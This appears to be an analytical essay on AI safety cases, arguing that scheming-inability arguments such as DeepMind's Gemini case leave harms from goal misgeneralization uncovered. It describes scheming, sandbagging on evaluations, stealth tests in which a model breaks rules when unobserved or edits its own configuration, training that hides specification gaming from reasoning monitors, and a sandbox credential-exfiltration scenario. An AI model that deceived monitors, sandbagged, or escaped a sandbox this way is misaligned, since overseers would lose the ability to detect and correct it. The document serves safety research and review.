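# Deployment harms that scheming-inability safety arguments leave uncovered

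## What safety cases, scheming and goal misgeneralization are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare followed. Since 2024 it has also drawn wide interest in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

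An AI developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot scheme, meaning that it lacks the abilities needed to covertly and strategically pursue goals the developer did not intend. This argument can be correct and still leave many harms uncovered, because a model can cause harm without hiding anything. The clearest example is goal misgeneralization, in which a model that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal when given new inputs.

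### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. Its sample objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope might state who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer has the burden of proof, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. A list of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case, because the main claim must be about the outcome.

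Engineers often lay out the reasoning in a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This is supported by three smaller claims about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency protocol. The evidence for the protocol claim is a successful test, and an argument connects the two. That argument holds only if the test resembled a real emergency, so the safety case has to state this as a separate claim.

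A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it stands, breaks a step in a safety case. In the cyberattack fragment it is evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give a simpler one. A safety case for a small drone includes the requirement that it can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes. Defeaters come in three types, and the drone can illustrate each:

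- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as a record of a crash in the same wind would.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for instance by showing that the wind gauge was faulty.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference. The flight records may be accurate and still say little about high altitudes if every test flight stayed near the ground.

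Small doubts about individual components add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues calculate that if a fragment has seven independent components that must all hold, 95% confidence in its conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component.

Safety engineers have complained about how the AI field uses safety cases. In older industries, the case starts at the design stage and continues until the operator retires the system, whereas AI safety cases tend to begin at the deployment decision, with a report that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider this insufficient. They argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. The complaint applies especially to goal misgeneralization, because one would expect clean test results before the failure.

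*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into categories that most later work has kept. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. To support this, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways of causing the harm and designs test tasks that anyone using those methods would have to master. The developer then shows that the model fails the tasks even after extra training on them. In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestricted model might be able to cause the harm, but claims that monitoring and other safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer also accepts that the model might be able to cause the harm, but claims that it would not do so because it reliably behaves as intended. The paper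 adds a fourth category, deference, for a future in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisors.

Inability and control arguments both depend on the model's abilities staying below some threshold. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, a 2025 safety-case framework, therefore predicts that both will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, which leaves trustworthiness arguments. The main difficulties with those, according to Clymer and colleagues, are distribution shift (a systematic difference between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use) and rare inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour.

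### Scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheming system as one that is misaligned, covert and strategic at the same time. A misaligned system has objectives that differ from those its developers intended. A covert system conceals its objectives and abilities from human oversight, and may cooperate while someone is watching. A strategic system carries out plans of several steps rather than only reacting to events. Some earlier writers used the word only for systems that deceive their developers during training. This definition is broader and also includes systems that start to scheme after deployment.

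A schemer has to recognise that someone with opposing goals can influence whether it achieves its own. It then has to act on this by playing along and waiting, evading or disabling the oversight, or trying to change the other party's goals. Three abilities make this possible in practice.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) include knowing how supervisors will respond to a given behaviour and which interface the model uses to act on the world. They treat situational awareness as a matter of degree that behavioural tests can measure, and do not take it to imply consciousness. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their test questions, which covered subjects such as a model's own architecture and training.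 Situational awareness gives a scheming model a reason to hide and some sense of when it needs to.

Stealth is the ability to act against oversight without being noticed. A model might understand its situation perfectly and still leave obvious traces in the logs.

Hidden reasoning lets a model conceal its plan. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a monitor can read them. Balesni and colleagues distinguish visible scheming reasoning, which a human or a second AI system would easily spot in the output, from obfuscated reasoning, which is disguised in the output, and hidden reasoning, which leaves no visible text. A model limited to visible reasoning can still plan to deceive, but the plan will appear in its output.

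They also split the risk into factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

A scheming-inability argument addresses the first factor. The argument is that a model cannot cause the harm in question by scheming because it lacks abilities that scheming requires. Google DeepMind has published a case of this type. If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product. But the product measures only harm through scheming, so it leaves out any damage that a model with a wrong goal and no skill at concealment does before somebody intervenes.

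### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers had discussed the possibility informally since at least 2016. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided the first experimental demonstrations. An earlier version had circulated in 2021 under the name "objective robustness failure". The researchers trained small neural networks to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward.

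In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, 10 in total, so the reward correctly describes the intended goal. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not rely on memorising a route. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right had worked as well as getting the coin throughout training, and it was apparently easier to learn. Moving right was a proxy goal, which is a goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

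Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often the trained agent missed the coin when it was invisible. The agent missed the visible coin less often, which suggests that the coin influenced it slightly. When Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

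The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, which were moving right in the agent's behavior and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

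Varying the coin's position during training largely removed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, and more variation helped further. In the replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Other tasks can require more variation. In a related maze game, where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The remedy also requires knowing which feature to vary, since the CoinRun levels already differed in nearly everything except the coin's position.

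In a safety case, the CoinRun result is an undercutting defeater. The agent had an excellent record on the original levels, and the record was accurate, but it gave no support to the claim that the agent was pursuing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally. Their definition compares two probabilities for τ, the sequence of states and actions an agent produces. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that something pursuing a goal would produce τ, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action, would produce it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). They checked the definition on a simple grid, where a policy that reliably headed for the goal's former location counted as goal-directed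 with probability 0.9999, while one that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorised path scored about 0.07.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization suits a safety case best because it applies to any learning system, including language models. Under this definition, the model received correct feedback in training, but in a new setting its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one, even though it has the capabilities the intended goal requires. A model counts as having those capabilities if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it perform well.

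Their main example is an agent that follows a guide. In a three-dimensional world with obstacles, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent's observations included its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour. The failure was not designed into the agent, which another team had built to study how agents learn from one another.

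The result was so bad because the agent was competent. By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and an agent stuck like that usually scores about zero.

A language model can fail in a similar way without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer first asks the user for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was before giving the right answer. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question. This mistake is harmless, but it has the same structure as the coin example.

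### One task, four failures

Suppose a firm trains an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The intended goal is to pay what the firm owes. In training, the firm owed payment on every invoice with a valid order number. Later the firm starts cancelling orders, and their numbers stay in the system alongside a list of cancellations that the agent can read.

| Failure | What the agent does | Score on the training objective | Concealment |
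|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Misreads a new invoice format and pays wrong sums that fit no pattern | Low | None |
| Specification gaming | Earns reward for each invoice that leaves the queue, so it marks difficult ones "disputed" and pays nobody | High | None needed |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pays every invoice with a valid order number, cancelled or not, and records each payment accurately | High in training, low on the new invoices | None |
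| Scheming | Pays cancelled orders only when no auditor is checking, and records them as live | High while auditors check | Deliberate |

Specification gaming means scoring well on a flawed training objective in a way its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the training objective is correct, but the agent scores badly on it.

That test requires knowing what the training rewarded, which is sometimes unclear. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on harmless questions and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such answers, in which case the problem was the objective. Goal misgeneralization can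 also be hard to distinguish from incompetence. An image classifier learned to associate skin cancer with the rulers that appear in some medical photographs. Its failure could be called goal misgeneralization, because it detects rulers well, or incompetence, because it detects cancer badly.

Scheming and goal misgeneralization can overlap, because misgeneralization is about how a model acquired its goal and scheming is about how it pursues that goal. In the table, both agents pursue the same wrong goal, paying anything with an order number, but the schemer has also worked out that the accountants would correct it and has taken steps to prevent that. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that acquires an undesired goal, knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down, and behaves perfectly throughout training. A successful scheming-inability argument rules out that model, but not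 the agent that openly pays cancelled orders. That agent causes non-scheming harm, which is harm from misdirected behaviour that involves no strategy to hide the model's goals from its overseers.

### Behaviour and inner goals

Some researchers doubt that these experiments show anything about goals. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, points out that an observer sees only what a system does, so the examples establish misgeneralization of behaviour. The CoinRun agent may have no goal of moving right, only a habit or a crude rule that happens to look purposeful. Hadshar also notes that every example found by then came from a demonstration, often with an obvious gap between training and test, and that none had caused real-world harm.

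The second point was fair in 2023, before the recent incidents with deployed agents. Shah and colleagues say that they built many of their examples to display the failure, and that such examples are little evidence of how often it happens in practice. The early experiments prove that the failure can occur, but they don't provide a rate that a safety case could use.

The first point matters less for a safety case than for a theory of machine minds, because the top claim of a safety case is about outcomes. If a system pays for a cancelled order, the firm loses the same amount whether a goal or a habit produced the payment. Hadshar argues that if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is functionally misaligned, whatever its internal representations look like. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the system to represent a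 goal internally or to want to pursue one.

Knowing how a model works internally still helps predict its behaviour. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to favoured outcomes. Such a model could find new routes to the wrong result in untested situations, where a model acting on learned habits might stall. They consider it an open question how much existing networks plan in this way. Partial knowledge of the internals can also mislead. Anyone who had studied only the CoinRun critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but when the wall was made permeable, the agent kept running past it.

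## Establishing what a scheming-inability argument claims

To judge a scheming-inability argument, a reviewer has to identify its top claim, the scope of that claim, the premises that lead to it, and the evidence for each premise. Any of these can be narrower than a quick reading suggests. For example, "The model cannot cause severe harm" may mean only that one version of the model, used inside one company, cannot cause a very large harm by scheming.

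### The probability that the argument lowers

A scheming-inability argument makes a claim about P(can scheme), the probability that a model is able to scheme. To get the risk from scheming, Balesni and colleagues multiply this by the probability that a model able to scheme will do so and the probability that its scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome. All three probabilities cover the model's whole lifecycle, because a scheming model could do damage before release, for instance by poisoning its successor's training data while the developer is using the model for research.

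A developer can try to show that any of these terms is small:

| Argument | Term it makes small | Reason the developer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | P(can scheme) | The model lacks the situational awareness or the reasoning that scheming requires |
| Alignment | P(will scheme, given that it can) | Training is unlikely to produce a schemer, or evaluations would catch one before deployment |
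| Harm inability | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes) | The model could not cause the outcome even if nobody tried to stop it |
| Harm control | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes) | Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to subvert them |

Balesni and colleagues consider the science behind alignment arguments too immature for a safety case to rely on them alone, so they use these arguments only to support the others.

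Even a perfect inability argument can leave most of the risk of a disaster in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the terms are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, so the chance of a disaster through scheming is 0.001. Suppose the same model also has a 0.01 chance of causing that disaster openly, by competently pursuing a wrong goal. The total chance is then at most 0.011. A perfect inability argument sets P(can scheme) to zero and lowers the total to 0.01, which removes about a tenth of the risk. Balesni and colleagues expect any numbers that developers could produce with current methods to be miscalibrated, and they recommend using the product to structure the reasoning.

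The product also excludes harms from misuse by people, and from misalignment and scheming that are unlikely to be catastrophic.

### Google DeepMind's top claim and its scope

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Phuong et al., 2025) is a good one to practise on because its argument is unusually explicit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes an outside review of it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

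The argument's top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing objectives that its developers did not intend. This claim covers only severe harm, and only when the model causes it by covertly pursuing such objectives.

"Covertly" confines the claim to scheming. The invoice agent that openly pays cancelled orders is outside it, however much money the firm loses.

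"Severe" excludes smaller harms, but DeepMind's paper does not define the word. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers reply that nobody can check a safety property without a definition. For their own work, they set the threshold at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Under that threshold, an agent that quietly cost a customer $50 million would not be a counterexample to the claim.

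"Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone or a larger system with long-term memory, tools, guardrails and a scaffold (the software that lets a model work as an agent). The difference matters because a model with more tools and a longer memory may pass a test that the model alone failed.

The scope is also unclear. DeepMind applies the case to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. If it means all of Google, the same inability evidence would have to support a far riskier deployment. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind meant to include harm from mistakes, or harm from a person misusing a model that is itself scheming.

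The case also needs an end date or a condition that ends it. Situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth make a product more useful, so DeepMind is working to increase abilities whose absence the case relies on. Barrett and colleagues recommend specifying, in a sub-argument, what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

In all these criticisms, the reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether DeepMind used it to make one or published it as exploratory research. Many of the gaps would be ordinary in a research paper.

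### The two premises

DeepMind's reasoning has a simple form:

- **Necessity premise:** to cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
- **Inability premise:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
- **Conclusion:** Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Let H stand for severe harm by scheming, S for the required stealth and A for the required awareness. The premises are H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, which together imply ¬H. A critic must therefore dispute the first premise or show that the model might have both abilities. Because the model only has to lack one ability, the developer has some protection if the stealth tests are in doubt but the awareness tests are not, though a flaw that affects both sets of tests removes this protection.

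DeepMind argues that the model is unlikely both to be able to scheme and to cause severe harm by scheming. This is weaker than claiming that the model cannot scheme, and it combines P(can scheme) with the last term of the product. A model with poor stealth could form a covert plan, attempt it and get caught, and DeepMind's claim would still be true. A reviewer should therefore not take the argument as evidence that the model never deceives anybody.

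The necessity premise also depends on a list of threats. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the premise and ties it to the threats of code sabotage, research sabotage and decision sabotage. In each of these, a model works against the people who oversee it, so it plausibly needs some stealth. The premise covers every way of causing severe harm only if the list is complete.

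DeepMind supports the awareness half of the necessity premise by appealing to expert consensus, citing work by Cotra and by Ngo and colleagues. According to the reviewers, these sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a "basic" level is the minimum needed for severe harm.

The stealth half relies on a comparison with employees. DeepMind claims that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. It infers that an AI model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of those most skilled people. DeepMind labels the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or case study behind the claim, and they call it an intuitive analogy.

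They also consider the analogy weak. AI systems act faster than employees and on a larger scale, can make the same error in many copies at once, and can produce more output than people can realistically review. Reviewers may also defer to the machine or stop paying attention after too many alerts. Barrett and colleagues also cite historical accidents in which people did severe damage without stealth.

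### How strongly the tests support the inability premise

DeepMind tests the abilities with small tasks. In the stealth challenges, the model receives a devious objective and has to achieve it without raising suspicion. In one of these, Strategic Rule Breaking, the model acts as a customer-support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible. It can work faster by breaking the ticket-handling rules, but a separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when it is least likely to get caught.

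The situational-awareness challenges test whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular software environment. In Max Tokens, the model has to write a long output, but a configuration file limits it to very short ones. It can succeed only if it notices the limit and edits its own configuration.

In the stealth challenges, the testers supply the devious goal. The tests therefore measure whether a model could carry out a covert plan, and a low score doesn't show which goals it would pursue on unfamiliar inputs. For example, the CoinRun agent would fail every challenge, even though it pursues the wrong goal on unfamiliar levels.

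To grade this evidence, the reviewers used confirmation theory. For a claim C and a body of evidence E, they asked how much more one would expect to see E if C were true than if it were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(E, given C) / P(E, given not-C)

The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues published no ratios because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. Instead, they used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They considered whether the tests capture the ability, whether the model reliably did badly on them, and whether the result carries over to deployment.

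For both stealth and situational awareness, the results moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly confirm that it lacks the ability in the form that matters in deployment. The inability premise depends on the deployment claim, so it is also only weakly supported.

Several problems lower the grade. The situational-awareness tests cover a narrow range, and the stealth tests are less independent of one another than their number suggests. It is unclear whether the tested system has the tools and accumulated context that a deployed one would have. DeepMind also doesn't prove that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. Sandbagging is especially problematic in a test of scheming abilities, because a model that has the abilities and wants to hide them would fail just as a model without them would.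 The more likely one thinks sandbagging is, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1.

A weak grade is not evidence that the model has the abilities. The grades are also one team's judgement. The team found that grading helped its members look at the evidence from different angles, but did not find the grades themselves directly useful. The reviewers' broader objection is that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect are not enough, on their own, for a high-stakes deployment decision, and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

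### The acceptance rule in the Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's general rule for releasing models uses the same style of reasoning. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind sets each level by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1 also introduced lower levels, called tracked capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes these as thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

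DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if an assessment finds that the model reaches no tracked or critical level. Its stated reason is that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios. This inability argument is broader than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it also covers misuse and the acceleration of AI research.

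The acceptance rule has the same weak point as the necessity premise. A path to harm that DeepMind did not analyse, and that requires less capability than the levels describe, triggers no threshold. The rule also sets no condition on the propensities (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do) of a model below every level, so an agent with a proxy goal and no skill at concealment could satisfy it. The framework leaves risks outside its scope to Google's other safety practices. A safety case that cites an acceptance decision under the framework should cite those practices separately if it relies on them.

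The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is the part of the framework closest to scheming. A model reaches it when it can discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting and get around basic oversight mechanisms. It must do these things well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Getting around basic oversight requires less skill than top human-level stealth, so a model could reach the tracked level while the conclusion of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case still held for it.

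Once a model reaches this level, DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk. It can accept that risk for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment if either the safeguards reduce it enough or the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would create a material risk. It must also judge that the model's weights are secure enough. DeepMind requires a written safety case only at a critical level, and in this domain those levels concern a model's effect on the pace and automation of AI research.

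The level was previously called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a critical level with almost the same definition in the Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025. Google DeepMind treated that earlier level as exploratory and set no explicit acceptance criteria for it. The April 2026 version moved the threshold to the lower category but gave it an acceptance rule, so a finding that a model lacks stealth and situational awareness now has a defined role in release decisions.

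### Whether the premise holds for newer Gemini models

DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the level. The model solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, roughly matching the Gemini 2.5 models. DeepMind ran these tests on a similar earlier version and expected the final one to perform about the same.

The report also contains an inability argument. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts accepted that such behaviour could occasionally affect users of real agents, but judged severe harm very unlikely because they considered the model not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. This argument covers only severe harm, and it rests entirely on inability because the testers had already seen the propensity. It therefore depends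 on the evidence of inability, which the reviewers later graded as weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three months later the margin had shrunk. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the new model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness challenges, including Max Tokens, that no other model had solved consistently. Its stealth was similar to that of Gemini 3 Pro, and its results on the remaining awareness challenges were inconsistent, so DeepMind placed it below the alert threshold, an early-warning mark below a critical level. DeepMind assumes that if a model is below this threshold, no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The premise therefore depended more on the stealth results for Gemini 3.1 Pro than it had for the earlier model.

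Those results may have missed a relevant ability. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a very strong ability to control what its written reasoning shows, stronger than that of any model current in autumn 2026. Nobody knew this when DeepMind released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. DeepMind had checked the legibility of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning and found 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible, but a model can write readable reasoning by default and still be able to leave things out. Control over visible reasoning is one of the abilities a schemer would use, though it is not the same as top human-level stealth. Its discovery after release is an undermining defeater in a safety case, because it suggests that the set of tests was incomplete.

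Google DeepMind made a new assessment of its next generation in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which assesses the tracked and critical levels for loss of control separately. The report also includes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risk, which sets out its key assumptions, and an alignment assessment that covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach. The framework requires an assessment of remaining misalignment risk once a model reaches the tracked level, but DeepMind can do more than the minimum, so such an assessment doesn't prove that Argon reached that level.

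A passage that Cheng quotes from the Argon report shows how training can make a model's reasoning less revealing. DeepMind analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. The share of specification gaming instances that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the thoughts, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The model need not have intended to hide anything, but a monitor that reads the reasoning would still have missed more of the gaming.

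The February results for Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore cannot support the premise that Gemini 4 Argon is unable to scheme. A safety case for Argon has to cite stealth and situational-awareness findings from tests of Argon itself, with the tools and memory it will have in deployment. Until those findings are cited, the premise remains open.

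## Listing the harms the argument does not rule out

Misdirected behaviour by a deployed model can lead to severe harm with or without scheming. If a reviewer classifies each deployment by the first severe harm it leads to, the two cases cannot overlap, and their probabilities add up:

P(severe harm) = P(severe harm through scheming) + P(severe harm without scheming)

Misuse by people falls outside both terms. Suppose a scheming-inability argument succeeds and shows that the scheming term is at most some small number ε. The total then lies in this range:

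P(severe harm without scheming) ≤ P(severe harm) ≤ ε + P(severe harm without scheming)

Even if ε is zero, the total could be anything from 0 to 1, because nothing in the argument limits the non-scheming term.

Taking away a model's ability to scheme can increase non-scheming harm. If the scheming invoice agent could no longer hide its behaviour but kept its goal, it might pay cancelled orders even while auditors were checking. The firm would probably catch it sooner, but any money lost before then would be non-scheming harm. Removing the ability to scheme lowers the total risk only to the extent that open misbehaviour leads to earlier correction.

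Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheming-inability argument assumes a model without scheming reasoning is highly unlikely to cause the unacceptable outcomes in some other way. They give an example of how this could fail: a malicious person fine-tunes a model to insert vulnerabilities into critical code, and the model carries out a plan it could not have devised. A developer could support the assumption by showing that tight security kept anyone from poisoning the training data, that the model could not cause the harm even after such fine-tuning, or that control measures would catch it. Data security does not help against goal misgeneralization, because a model can learn a proxy goal from clean data and a correct reward, as happened in CoinRun, so the developer has to show that the model could not do the damage or that controls would stop it.

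### The breadth of DeepMind's top claim

The text of DeepMind's paper addresses severe harm via scheming, but the top claim in its safety case diagram is broader, stating that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett and colleagues list this mismatch first among their defeaters. Read literally, the claim covers goal misgeneralization, correlated failures across many copies of a model, and misuse, but the evidence consists of tests for stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues recommend that DeepMind either state the mechanism and scope in the claim or add arguments for the other pathways.

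DeepMind cites a paper by Ngo and colleagues for the situational-awareness premise. But as Barrett and colleagues note, that paper also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness, including goal misgeneralization.

The broad wording was apparently intentional. The review team asked DeepMind about the top claim before starting work, and understood it to assume that oversight would prevent severe harm regardless of whether the model was aligned or scheming. If that is true, a model that cannot evade oversight cannot cause severe harm of any kind. The broad claim therefore depends on whether severe harm requires evading oversight.

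### Severe harm under ordinary oversight

Oversight can stop a failure that nobody is hiding only if somebody looks in time and recognises the problem. In at least four situations, this does not happen or is not enough.

**The harm is complete before anyone reviews it.** On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. Barrett and colleagues use both incidents as counterexamples to DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Neither incident required concealment. The faulty changes had a privileged route into live systems,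 and the ordinary controls failed.

They also mention the French bank Société Générale, but that example is weaker because the trader behind its 2008 losses hid his positions with fictitious trades.

Only CrowdStrike clearly meets the review team's $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, and at that rate it would have reached $1 billion in about 98 minutes. If damage accumulates steadily, then:

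loss ≈ damage per minute × (minutes until somebody notices + minutes until somebody stops it)

An invoice agent that wrongly pays out $50,000 a day would need about 55 years to lose $1 billion, so almost any accounting department would stop it in time. Other damage does not build up steadily. Balesni and colleagues point out that a short sequence of actions could be catastrophic, for instance if a model copies out the weights of another model that can develop biological weapons; detecting the copying even a minute later may be too late to prevent the harm.

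**Reviewers see the behaviour but don't recognise the harm.** DeepMind notes that a model with superhuman skill in coding or cybersecurity might need little stealth to do things its human overseers can't follow. People also miss problems caused by less capable models. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. This shows how much people can overlook, though it isn't an example of open harm because the testers had given the models a covert goal.

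A team's ability to notice problems can also decline. Barrett and colleagues describe a pathway in which a team first uses a model for unit tests and documentation, sees good work, and gradually gives it more autonomy, until the model writes most of the software and nobody fully understands it. The only ability the model needs for this is agency, and it can happen even if the model is fully aligned. Barrett and colleagues consider this pathway highly plausible unless the organisation has robust oversight. If a wrong goal appears at that point, few people could spot it.

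**Many instances make the same error.** Copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a harmful error each day. If the errors are independent, about one agent fails per day and the staff can deal with it. Now suppose the agents share a proxy goal that causes a harmful error only on a certain input, which they all receive on one day in 1,000. The average number of errors is the same, but the firm will typically have a perfect safety record for a couple of years before all 1,000 agents fail at once.

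Shared access adds to this problem. Each instance may have only the permissions it needs, but together the instances may have close to administrator rights over the whole network. Companies generally designed their oversight for a single human insider.

**Operators supply the access and the context.** An engineer might paste internal security documentation into the prompt, so the model doesn't need to discover its surroundings. Someone might also switch off a confirmation step that the model would otherwise have to evade. The surrounding software can have the same effect. Memory that persists between sessions gives a model knowledge of its deployment, and a scaffold that splits a task into many steps can produce a harmful sequence in which no single step triggers a monitor. DeepMind's tests would miss these effects because they assess only the language model, which is one of eleven components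 in the review team's description of a deployed system.

Barrett and colleagues give three scenarios in which an employee unintentionally sets up the harm:

| Scenario | What happens | Necessary abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Badly isolated test | A researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and internet access. The agent collects credentials, sends them outside and establishes a lasting foothold there | Cybersecurity, long-horizon planning |
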